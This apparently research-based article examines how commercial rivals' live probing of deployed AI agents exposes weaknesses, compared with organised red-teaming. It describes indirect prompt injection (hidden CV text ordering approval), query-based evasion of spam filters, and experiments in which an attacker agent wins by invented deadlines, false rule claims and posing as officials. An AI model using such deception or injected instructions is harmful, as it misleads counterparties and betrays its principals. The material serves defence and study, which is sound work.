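# Adversarial deployment as unplanned red-teaming: what rivals' live probing reveals about AI systems

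## How weaknesses in deployed AI systems come to light

Companies now use AI systems to trade shares, place advertisements, filter mail, screen job applicants and negotiate purchases. Many of the outsiders these systems deal with gain when the systems make mistakes. Developers look for such mistakes by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on its owner's behalf. Outsiders also find them, on purpose or by luck, and keep the profit. *Adversarial deployment* is the live use of an AI system among parties who gain when it fails. Every encounter with these parties tests the system, whether or not anyone intends it to. No single field of research specialises in the question of whether these encounters expose weaknesses faster than organised testing does, and at whose expense.

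In a hypothetical case, a retailer buys its stock through an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. A supplier sells through another. In one negotiation, the supplier's agent mentions that its offer expires at five o'clock, and the retailer's agent immediately raises its bid. The supplier's agent keeps notes on past deals, so in the next negotiation it makes up a deadline and again gets a better price. Within weeks, it mentions a deadline in every negotiation. Neither agent reports the pattern, so managers see only a good quarter at the supplier and slightly higher stock prices at the retailer.

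Such encounters between companies were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs under strict limits, such as answering customers' queries from a handbook. Consumers' own agents had wider scope and were beginning to use those services. The study lists the supplier's trick, in which one agent identifies a flaw in another and builds a strategy on it, among the failures to expect once agents from different organisations bargain.

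The first deadline message was a *probe*, meaning one input or action whose result tells the sender something about how another system behaves. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a probe as a technique that tries to access a system in order to learn about it. Live rivalry needs a wider definition, because the sender may not be trying to learn anything. For example, the supplier's first offer may really have expired at five. The later, made-up deadlines are an *exploit*, which means both the use of a weakness for gain and the repeatable method of doing so.

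The retailer is both the buying agent's *owner*, the company that runs the system and can repair it, and its *principal*, the person or company the agent acts for. These roles are separate when a shopper uses a purchasing agent that a technology company runs. The shopper then loses the money, while the company is able to repair the agent. The ability to repair can also be divided, because different organisations often train the model and build the application on top of it, as NIST (2025) observes in a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The retailer could add a rule about deadlines to its agent's instructions but could not retrain the underlying model. If the retailer passes on its higher costs, its customers are *bystanders*, people harmed by a contest between systems they don't run.

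Finally, the supplier's agent is an *adaptive opponent*, meaning that it changes its tactics based on the results of earlier attempts. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) argue that deployed agents face opponents that probe, adapt and exploit whatever the agent reveals. Their likely tactics include feigned constraints and hard bargaining that nobody would call malicious. An opponent needs only an interest in the outcome to behave this way.

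### Testing on purpose and testing by accident

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The name later passed into computer security, where NIST's *red team* entry describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" in order to improve the defender's security. *Organised red-teaming* of AI likewise consists of authorised attempts to make a system fail so that its owner can learn of the weakness and repair it. Professional teams work under rules of engagement, which fix in advance what they may attack and how. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testers still need to borrow such rules from older security practice.

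An owner can organise the work in several ways. An in-house team can start early and handle material too sensitive for outsiders. Outside contractors and invited experts bring some independence and knowledge that the owner lacks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions scientists who assessed a model's grasp of laboratory safety. A public competition opens the system to a crowd under set conditions. Participants need no training in attack, and according to *Reality Check* (2025), they find failures that experts may not consider, such as those across languages and cultures. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. Bounty hunters work for money, as the supplier's agent in effect does, but the owner pays them and gets the report.

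All of these forms are limited because testers see a particular version of the system for a particular period. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product fully represents the protections in production, and by then users already have access to it. NIST adds that evaluations, including red-teaming and bounties, may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

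In adversarial deployment, unlike most planned red-teaming, opponents face the real product alongside other rivals, with real money at stake and no end date. The presence of rivals can matter by itself. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a bargaining agent trained only in isolated negotiations found far fewer matches once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. But no one in adversarial deployment has a duty to tell the owner about the weaknesses it exposes. Planned red-teaming and adversarial deployment could in principle overlap. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes continuous red-teaming inside markets of agents.

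### Four kinds of opponent

All these opponents are loosely called rivals, but a commercial rival is strictly a *direct competitor*, a firm that wants the same customers. The European Commission (2024), in its notice on market definition, identifies actual competitors as those capable of constraining a firm's commercial decisions. Competitors do use each other's live AI systems on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But the aim that Anthropic describes was to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. So although the case is good evidence of how much access a competitor can obtain, it does little to show that competitors look for flaws.

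The supplier and the retailer are *counterparties*, who both want a deal but disagree about the price. If one side has a better bargaining agent, it gains money at the other's expense without taking any of its customers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports such losses for users of weaker agents in simulated consumer deals. Counterparties have some reason for restraint, since the supplier wants the retailer to stay in business and to keep using an agent that concedes easily.

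Other adversaries try to evade a *gatekeeper*, such as a mail filter, an advertising platform's review system or a program that screens job applications. Spammers want their mail to get through and have no filter of their own to sell. Outright *criminals* want money, data or control of the system, and have no legitimate dealings with the owner to protect.

One actor can have more than one of these relations, as a spammer who sends fraudulent offers does. The relation affects what happens after someone discovers a weakness. A counterparty profits only while the weakness lasts and so has a strong reason to keep quiet, whereas a direct competitor might gain customers from a public failure. Decades of records about spam therefore provide a good deal of evidence about adaptive opponents but little about how competing companies treat each other.

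### From weakness to lesson

For a weakness to end as a lesson that other owners can use, six things have to happen:

1. *Probe*: an input produces a result that reveals the weakness.
2. *Exploit*: someone uses the weakness for gain. (A red team stops at a demonstration.)
3. *Notice*: the owner realises that something is wrong.
4. *Diagnosis*: the owner works out which inputs cause the failure, and why.
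5. *Repair*: the owner removes the weakness or makes it much harder to use.
6. *Sharing*: other owners of similar systems learn of the weakness and the remedy.

Rivals probe and exploit each other's deployed systems without any outside help because doing so is profitable, but this may not bring the weaknesses to light. In the retailer's records, each bad deal looks like an ordinary purchase at a price within the agent's limit, so no one has a reason to investigate. Good logs can improve the owner's chances of noticing an attack. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, and that their failed attempts may give them away early. A counterparty that probes through polite business messages gives no such warning.

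Diagnosis is harder when more than one company is involved. Reid and colleagues stress that each organisation can see only its own logs, so the retailer can read the deadline messages but not the notes that would show the deadlines were false. Examining the model itself may not help either, because, as Sinha and colleagues write, people understand these systems mainly from their inputs and outputs.

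Programmers can often close a hole in conventional software with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues list well-known weaknesses of AI models that have no known fix. In security generally, people share what they find through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately and the two agree when to publish. Reid and colleagues warn that without shared incident reports, other organisations may have to discover the same failure for themselves.

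Organised red-teaming makes weaknesses easier to notice and diagnose, because testers report what they find and know exactly what they sent. But it doesn't guarantee that the weaknesses get fixed. Majumdar and colleagues call the exercise "performative" unless the owner tracks, ranks and fixes the problems found, and checks that the fixes don't cause new ones.

### Four delays, and the harm before repair

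People who claim that one method is "faster" usually don't say which stage they mean. Four delays matter, each measured from the day the system goes into service: the time until someone first exploits a weakness, until the owner notices it, until it is repaired, and until the public learns of it.

Suppose the retailer's agent first overpays the supplier's agent on day 9, an accountant spots the pattern on day 111, an engineer fixes it on day 125, and the public never hears of it. Now suppose the retailer had hired a red team at launch, the team had found the same weakness on day 12, and the retailer had fixed it on day 20. The supplier's agent would still have found the weakness three days before the red team, but the owner would have learned of it 99 days sooner and repaired it 105 days sooner. Whether live rivalry or the red team did better depends on whether we count discovery by anyone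 or only discovery the owner can act on. A red team that works before launch can even make the delay to notice negative, because the owner can learn of the weakness before a rival exploits it.

The four events do not always happen in the same order. For example, a user may publish an exploit before the owner has a fix, and others may copy it in the meantime. Investigators can usually date the first exploitation only by working backwards after someone has noticed it. Weaknesses that nobody notices therefore never enter the records, and the recorded delays are probably shorter than the true ones.

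Time alone is a poor guide to damage, so a second measure is the harm done before repair. At a steady loss of *r* per day, this harm equals *r* × (day of repair − day of first exploitation). If the retailer overpays by €400 on each of 25 orders a week, it loses €10,000 a week, or about €166,000 over the 116 days from day 9 to day 125. With the red team's repair on day 20, the loss is about €16,000.

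Real losses are rarely so steady. They grow if other suppliers find the same trick, and they can come all at once. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its company to a deal or handed data to another organisation, the company cannot undo this alone, and any remedy moves only as fast as people or the law. A weakness that lasts an hour may therefore cost more than one that lasts a year. The supplier also gains part of what the retailer loses, so the figure depends on whether one counts losses to the owner, to everyone, or only to bystanders.

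### Indirect prompt injection

*Indirect prompt injection*, a weakness found in all four relations, means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page, email or shared document, so that the system acts against its user's wishes. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to approve the application. The candidate does this without accessing the recruiter's software. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the parties usually involved as a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task.

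The trick works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, the user's request and whatever the system has just fetched as one stream of text, and it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of a reliable way to separate instructions from data. A chatbot may produce a slanted summary as a result. An agent that can open pages and use tools may take actions nobody requested or reveal private information. NIST observes that the victim is often the system's own user.

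The job candidate is trying to get past a gatekeeper. A shop that plants text to steer an AI purchasing agent is a counterparty, a company that plants it to disparage a competing product is a direct competitor, and someone who plants it to extract passwords is a criminal. They all exploit the same technical flaw, though the willingness to report it surely differs.

Older software had a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can fix that with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the typed text as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix and advises owners to restrict what a system can do after it has read untrusted text. Filters that block known phrases help little, because attackers can keep rewording a request. An owner may be able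 to date the fix for one exploit, but the time needed to repair the underlying weakness has no clear limit.

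## What theory predicts about rivals' probing

How soon rivals find a weakness depends on how often they try and how well they aim. The simplest model treats their tries as independent. Suppose a system has one flaw, and each aimed probe (one sent in the hope of finding a weakness) hits it with probability *p*. Then *n* probes all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one hits with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

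Suppose one aimed probe in a million would hit a particular flaw. A red-teaming campaign of 1.8 million attempts would have about an 83% chance of finding it. If the same system handled 10 million interactions a day in live use, and one in 10,000 was hostile, it would receive 1,000 aimed probes a day, or 30,000 in a month. Those would have only about a 3% chance of finding the flaw. Live use produces far more traffic than the campaign, but nearly all of it comes from people who aren't looking for flaws.

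Rivals do much better if they can learn from each reply. If feedback makes every probe 100 times likelier to hit, the 3% becomes about 95%, and the average wait for a hit falls from 1,000 days to 10. But testers can learn from replies too, and with the same hundredfold gain, the campaign would almost certainly find the flaw within its first 100,000 attempts. Feedback therefore favours rivals only where they get information that testers lack, such as whether a trick still earns money against the finished product.

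Ordinary users can also hit the flaw by accident. Even if an ordinary interaction is 1,000 times less likely to hit it than an aimed probe, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of a month's 300 million interactions will. These users may not recognise the flaw, though, and so may neither exploit nor report it.

Real inputs differ in their chance of success. If the chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this formula to language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. For each request, they estimate the probability that an answer will show some unwanted behaviour. Many requests that the model nearly always refuses still work occasionally. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number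 of requests grows, so a small test can forecast the risk of a large deployment. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, they assumed that test and live requests come from the same distribution and that people seeking dangerous information don't adapt, and rivals are likely to violate both assumptions.

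The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that all the testers share a blind spot, perhaps because none of them speaks the language in which the flaw appears, and that otherwise each attempt has a two-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw. The average chance per attempt is still one in a million, but the campaign's chance of success falls from 83% to about 49%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

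### Why one attacker can beat many testers

Most systems have more than one flaw, which helps rivals because they need to find only one. If the invented system has 100 such flaws, a month of rivals' probes has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one, even without feedback. The campaign finds about 83 of the 100. If the owner repairs those before launch, rivals still have about a 40% chance of hitting one of the remaining 17 in the first month.

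The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made this argument about conventional software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a product with one million bugs, each of which takes an average of one billion hours of testing to appear, so that testers see one failure per 1,000 hours. An attacker with a day job, who can test for only 1,000 hours a year, therefore finds about one bug a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the evaluation laboratories, and can test for 10 million hours a year.

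Anderson wrote that after a year the defender has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. Both figures are ten times too high for his own inputs, so the defender's position is worse than he said. Ten million hours at one bug per 1,000 hours gives 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the million. He used the correct figures in a later textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance*, where he also gave the defender 50,000 computer science graduates and 100 million hours a year. He wrote that this defender will find the attacker's bug after ten years, but a billion hours of testing has only about a 63% chance of finding any particular bug.

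However, the defender in this example finds 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker. The attacker still gets in because he needs only one, while the defender has to find them all. If AI systems have many independent flaws, the argument implies that rivals will find something a red team missed, but not that they will find any given weakness sooner.

Anderson also considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers or a grey market for swapping findings, which is still much less effort than defence requires. A repair that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents a common memory error, would help the defender more. The defender can also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Indirect prompt injection has no known general fix, so the owner of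 an AI agent may instead have to limit what the agent can do.

In practice, some bugs are much easier to find than others. A bug that a share *E* of tests would trigger survives *t* random tests with probability e^(−*Et*), so testing removes the easy bugs first. Brady, Anderson and Ball show in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that the failure rate of the whole system therefore falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. Halving the failure rate requires doubling the total testing. The formula fits measurements of commercial software. Brady and colleagues add that one tester's results reveal little about how the software will perform for a customer who uses it differently, and that a second tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. Rivals are in a similar position to the second tester, because they bring their own aims and habits to a system that a red team has already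 tested.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson proved that making flaws easier to find, for example by publishing the source code, helps attackers and defenders equally, because testers with the same access will already have removed more flaws. The proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that searches are random and that owners fix flaws immediately. Owners are often slower. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them.

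The balance also changes if one side searches better. In Anderson's view, the testers a vendor hires are often much less skilled at spotting weaknesses than those who go after the product once it is on sale, including competitors. For example, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. This part of Anderson's paper is the most relevant to whether rivals find weaknesses faster than testers do, but it rests on experience and cases like this one rather than on the proof.

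### A filter and an evader who count their costs

In the cases so far, the flaws stayed in place while people looked for them, but in spam filtering both sides keep changing. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this contest as a game between a filter and an evader. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions, loses from mistakes, and may have to spend resources to examine some features of a message. The evader gains when spam gets through but loses some of that gain with each change to the message, since an advertisement altered too much no longer sells anything.

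Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, a common type that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The evader looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if the gain from getting through outweighs that effort. The filter can respond by estimating, for each innocent-looking message, how likely a spammer is to have produced that exact text by disguising another message.

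Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the evader's gain so that adding up to 20 words to a message was worthwhile. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any evasion and all 481 afterwards. A filter that took the evader into account missed 93. When the evader could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the evader-aware filter missed 164.

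This recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the evader knows the filter's scores. The evader moves once, believing the defender is unaware of any evasion, and the defender then adjusts the filter with full knowledge of the evader's method. Nobody has tampered with the training mail, and changing a message in several steps never costs less than changing it directly. The owner of a deployed system seldom knows this much about a rival.

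The researchers also ran the game for many rounds, and the version with added words never settled. The evader added innocent words to spam until the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. It then switched to other words, which made the original ones look innocent again, so it could go back to them. An owner in this position can't say when the weakness has been permanently fixed.

### What an evader can learn from test messages

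Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the evader knows how the filter works. Their evader can only send messages and see which ones get through. They asked how many messages it must send to find a disguise almost as good for the evader as the best one possible. In a survey, Biggio (2018) dates the field of adversarial machine learning to this work and that of Dalvi and colleagues, and argues that later researchers studying deep neural networks rediscovered much of what earlier researchers had found.

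These filters, such as naive Bayes, are linear classifiers, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. The evader starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and turns the blocked message into the accepted one by changing one feature at a time. The verdict must flip at some point, which shows the evader that the last feature it changed matters. The evader can use this feature to construct a message very close to the threshold. It can then work out the weight of each other feature by varying that feature until the verdict flips again.

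If the features can take any numerical value, this method gets as close as the evader likes to the smallest change that gets the message past the filter. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, roughly as a fixed power rather than exponentially. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the evader can still find a good disguise without knowing every weight, by starting from an accepted message and making it more like the original spam as long as the filter still accepts it. If all changes count equally, the result uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

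These theorems assume that the evader knows which features the filter examines and loses nothing by sending queries, and that the filter never changes. The paper also reports tests of a version of the method on filters trained for the study with 500,000 Hotmail messages. An evader choosing from 1,000 common English words needed a median of about 25,000 queries to disguise a message from the naive Bayes filter. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 261,000. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs in which the evader never found a first feature that mattered. At 1,000 hostile probes a day, 25,000 queries would take 25 days and 261,000 almost nine months. Trying every combination of words would take far more queries, but even these totals give an attentive owner plenty of chances to notice the probing.

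*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, measured how much the feedback helps spammers. It compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but learns its weights differently. The table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Evader's test messages | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
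| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to fool once the evader could test it. A good score on ordinary inputs may therefore be a poor predictor of how a system will perform against rivals. The table measures the length of the disguise, not the chance that a probe succeeds, so it can't confirm the hundredfold gain in the invented example. The theorems also don't apply directly to language-model agents, which are not linear and have no fixed list of features that a rival could test one by one.

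An evader must also weigh the number of test messages against the benefit. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By this reasoning, widely used systems should attract the most thorough probing. The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter frequently, so that the evader's knowledge goes out of date.

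### Exploit or report

Someone who finds a weakness can exploit it or report it. Let *g* be the daily gain from exploiting it, *L* the expected number of days before the owner stops the exploit, and *R* the reward for a report. A finder who cares only about money will exploit the weakness if *g* × *L* > *R*. At $1,000 a day for 50 days, exploitation brings in $50,000, five times as much as a $10,000 bounty. The owner could make reporting the better choice by offering more than $50,000, or by detecting and stopping such exploits in under 10 days on average.

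*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) subtracts the legal risk of being caught from the attacker's gain, and assumes that the owner pays only for the first valid report of a bug. The $10,000 bounty is therefore worth $5,000 to a finder with an even chance of being first. Legal risk probably varies a good deal between kinds of opponent. A password thief risks prison, but a supplier whose agent bargains aggressively may risk very little, so a bounty that tempts the thief might not tempt the supplier.

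The finder of a flaw can also influence how long it stays secret. The political scientist Axelrod (2014) modelled when to use a secret means of attacking a rival's computers, and introduced the terms *stealth* and *persistence*. As The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains, stealth is the ability to remain undiscovered when used, and persistence is the ability to remain undiscovered when not used. If a flaw is likely to disappear soon, its finder should use it quickly. But the finder can sometimes gain more by taking less each day. Suppose the finder takes $3,000 a day and the owner notices after 10 days. The total is $30,000, less than the $50,000 from taking $1,000 a day for 50 days. Rivals who plan ahead thus have a reason to keep their gains small enough to pass for normal business.

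Bounties can help even if they don't persuade anyone to stop exploiting flaws. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race between ethical hackers, who report flaws, and malicious ones, who exploit them. A higher bounty makes the ethical hackers search harder, so they more often find severe flaws first, though the programme may also cost more. This works only if ethical hackers can reach the flaw. The supplier in the previous section's example bargains with the retailer's agent every week, but a bounty hunter may never get to bargain with it.

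The gain from exploiting a flaw can be credit rather than money. Anderson described the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for successful operations, but its superiors will probably never learn of the attacks on Americans that a report would have prevented. The agency can therefore prefer secrecy even if a repair would be better for the country.

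### Selection by profit

Profit also influences which flaws people look for. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* models a malicious hacker who chooses how hard to search by weighing the expected gain against a cost that rises with the square of the effort. If the expected gain is zero, the hacker does best by not searching. Rivals who reason this way will not look for flaws they can't profit from, however much those flaws harm others.

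For example, suppose two haulage companies use AI agents to compete for loading slots at a warehouse, and both agents send lorries to queue overnight in a residential street. The residents are bystanders who lose sleep. Neither company can profit from this weakness in the other's agent, so neither has a reason to probe it.

The search model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose rivals aim 29,970 of their 30,000 monthly probes at a profitable flaw and only 30 at one that hurts bystanders. If each probe has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the flaw it is aimed at, rivals have about a 95% chance of finding the profitable flaw in a month and about a 0.3% chance of finding the other. An owner that relied on rivals to test its system would learn a lot about where it loses money but very little about harm to bystanders. A red team can look for whichever flaws its owner asks it to.

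The flaws that rivals find in pursuit of profit can still harm bystanders. The retailer's customers, for instance, may be harmed by a flaw that the supplier had good reason to look for. People can also discover problems by accident, whether or not there is any profit in finding them. The residents would notice the lorries, even if they had no idea that two AI agents had caused the problem.

### What the models leave out

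All these models explain discovery better than what follows it. The search model can estimate the time until someone first finds a flaw, but not how long the owner takes to notice, diagnose and repair it. The exploit-or-report calculation takes as given how long a flaw is expected to stay secret, but a realistic estimate can come only from records of how long past flaws stayed secret.

Owners of deployed systems also keep adding features and replacing the underlying models, which removes some flaws and creates others. Anderson suggested that new code might introduce bugs about as fast as repairs remove them. Both a red team's results and a rival's knowledge therefore go out of date.

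Most of the models also treat rivals as working alone. But a rival may sell an exploit to others or publish it. This increases the damage per day but probably shortens the time until the owner notices, so the total harm could rise or fall.

Finally, the models assume that opponents keep trying to beat each other. Some bidding algorithms learn to stop competing when they face one another repeatedly, and systems that have done so would gain little from probing each other.

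## Experiments in which one AI system is set against another

Theorists have to assume how often rivals attack a system, how much they learn from each attempt and whether the system changes. Experimenters can set these conditions and measure the losses. Some researchers have let AI agents trade with nobody looking for weaknesses, while others have trained an attacker against a single target, and the results differ greatly. No experiment of either kind has involved real commercial rivals, so the experiments can show what such rivals could do to each other's systems but not how often it happens.

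### An attacker that learns only from its profits

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues tested how much damage an opponent can do if it has no list of known attacks and only tries to earn more. An attacking agent plays a simple economic game against a target agent and improves using only its average profit as feedback. No human or AI judges whether the messages count as an attack.

The search changes only the attacker's instructions, not its underlying model. A program writes variations on the current instructions, plays each against the target several times, keeps the most profitable and then varies those. The researchers ran five rounds, with three variations on each of up to four surviving sets of instructions, so the search tried at most about 60 versions per target. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the attacker throughout. Each of six target models then played 20 games against the original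 attacker and 20 against the improved one.

In the ultimatum game, two players negotiate how to divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so a player's surplus is its share minus 30. They have ten turns between them to make and answer offers, and both end with zero if they can't agree. Any agreed split leaves a total surplus of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 units, and an even split gives each player 20. If the attacker's surplus is above 40, the target's must be below zero, so the target would have done better without a deal.

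The table shows the average surplus per game. The last column gives the target's results against the same attacker after a repair.

| Target model | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target before repair | Target after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
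| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, every pairing came close to an even split. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units out of 100 in all 20 games and lost 25 each time. An owner who tested these models only against the original attacker would have seen no reason to worry about any of them.

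GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1 units per game, although it looks like the most robust target if judged by the attacker's average profit of 39.1. The two averages add up to 26 instead of the 40 expected if every game ended in a deal, so probably only about 13 of the 20 games did. If so, the attacker earned about 60 units from each deal and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. Kimi-K2 made a deal every time and lost only 2.4 units per game, so ranking the targets by the attacker's profit would put these two in the wrong order. In the GPT-5.2 games, both sides ran on the same model, so the attacker's advantage came entirely from the search.

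The paper labels its confidence intervals for this game as intervals for the gain from the search, but they appear to describe the attacker's final surplus. For GPT-5.2, the gain was 18.85, which falls outside the interval of about 25 to 53, centred on 39.1. Separate significance tests compare the two conditions and support a real gain against all six targets.

The attacker also earned more in the other three games, again against every model. In one, it tried to rent a computer chip that was worth 80 to it and cost the seller 40 to provide. Five of the six sellers charged less than 40 on average, and GPT-OSS-120B charged about 20. In a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to both bidders, the attacker's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.2 to 29.15, so it was paying almost nothing to win. In the last game, a shared project cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player, and GPT-OSS-120B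 paid for the whole project every time, at a loss of 30.

Nobody told the attacker which tactics to use. The search favoured urgency, false claims about the rules, invented spending limits and repeated questions about the lowest price the other side would accept. In the auction, some versions of the attacker proposed that both sides bid low, then bid higher themselves. Others posed as officials or as the people running the test, and threatened penalties for further haggling. In the ultimatum game, one tactic was to confuse the target about which player would get which share.

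Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics and that many of its messages would look harmless in a security review. But when they sorted the messages into groups, every game had at least one group in which the attacker posed as an authority and gave the target orders. A real supplier might avoid such messages because they carry legal risk or would look bad if anyone read the logs. The published averages combine profits from deception with profits from ordinary hard bargaining, so they may overstate what a cautious rival could gain.

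To repair the target models, the researchers gave each one the transcripts of its most damaging games, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a few short rules, and added those rules to its instructions. Afterwards, all six targets made a profit in the ultimatum game, though none reached the 20 units of an even split. This method takes far less work than retraining a model, but the owner must first notice the losses to know which transcripts to use.

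The attacker had several advantages that a real rival might lack. The target stayed the same throughout the search, and the attacker could keep retrying without penalty. The repair also had an easy test, because the main results come from testing the repaired targets against the attacker whose tricks the rules describe. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary results against newly optimised attackers, in which most of the repaired targets held up well but a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair.

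### Thirty thousand odd strategies

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary bargaining with a wide search. In the experiment, run at Microsoft, a seller's agent valued its coffee beans at $4 each and a buyer's agent valued them at $8, so any price in between left both better off. When two copies of GPT-5.1 bargained with no special instructions, neither side made a loss in any of 1,000 games.

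The researchers then generated about 12 negotiating strategies from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them on subjects unrelated to trade. Some of the 30,000 strategies cited fictitious treaties, and others invented technical limits on what the buyer could pay. Buyers using these strategies got GPT-5.1 to sell at a loss in 0.5% of games. The figure was 0.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

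If ordinary bargaining had also led to losses in 0.5% of games, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 games would have been less than 1%. The strange strategies therefore exposed a weakness that ordinary bargaining rarely or never triggered.

Huang and colleagues think the strategies worked because they were unlike anything in the models' training. Developers train models to resist tricks that fool people, and human testers try the attacks they can think of. A person would dismiss an imaginary coffee treaty, so few testers would try one on a model. The targets did resist familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority.

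This seems to conflict with *Profit is the Red Team*, in which both of those tactics worked. Feedback may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues wrote their strategies in advance and did not refine them, so the 0.5% is an average over thousands of first drafts. The profit-driven attacker discarded its failures and improved on its successes. After at most about 60 versions, it had one that apparently worked on GPT-5.2 in about two games out of three. The games and models differ, so the comparison can't show how much feedback helps, but a rival would surely use it in the same way and drop the strategies that failed.

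### Losses in markets without an attack

A company can also lose money to a better bargainer that isn't looking for weaknesses. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee briefly about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

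Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, including the one whose deals were carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. All 186 real deals were therefore between Opus agents, and the comparison between models comes from simulated deals over real belongings.

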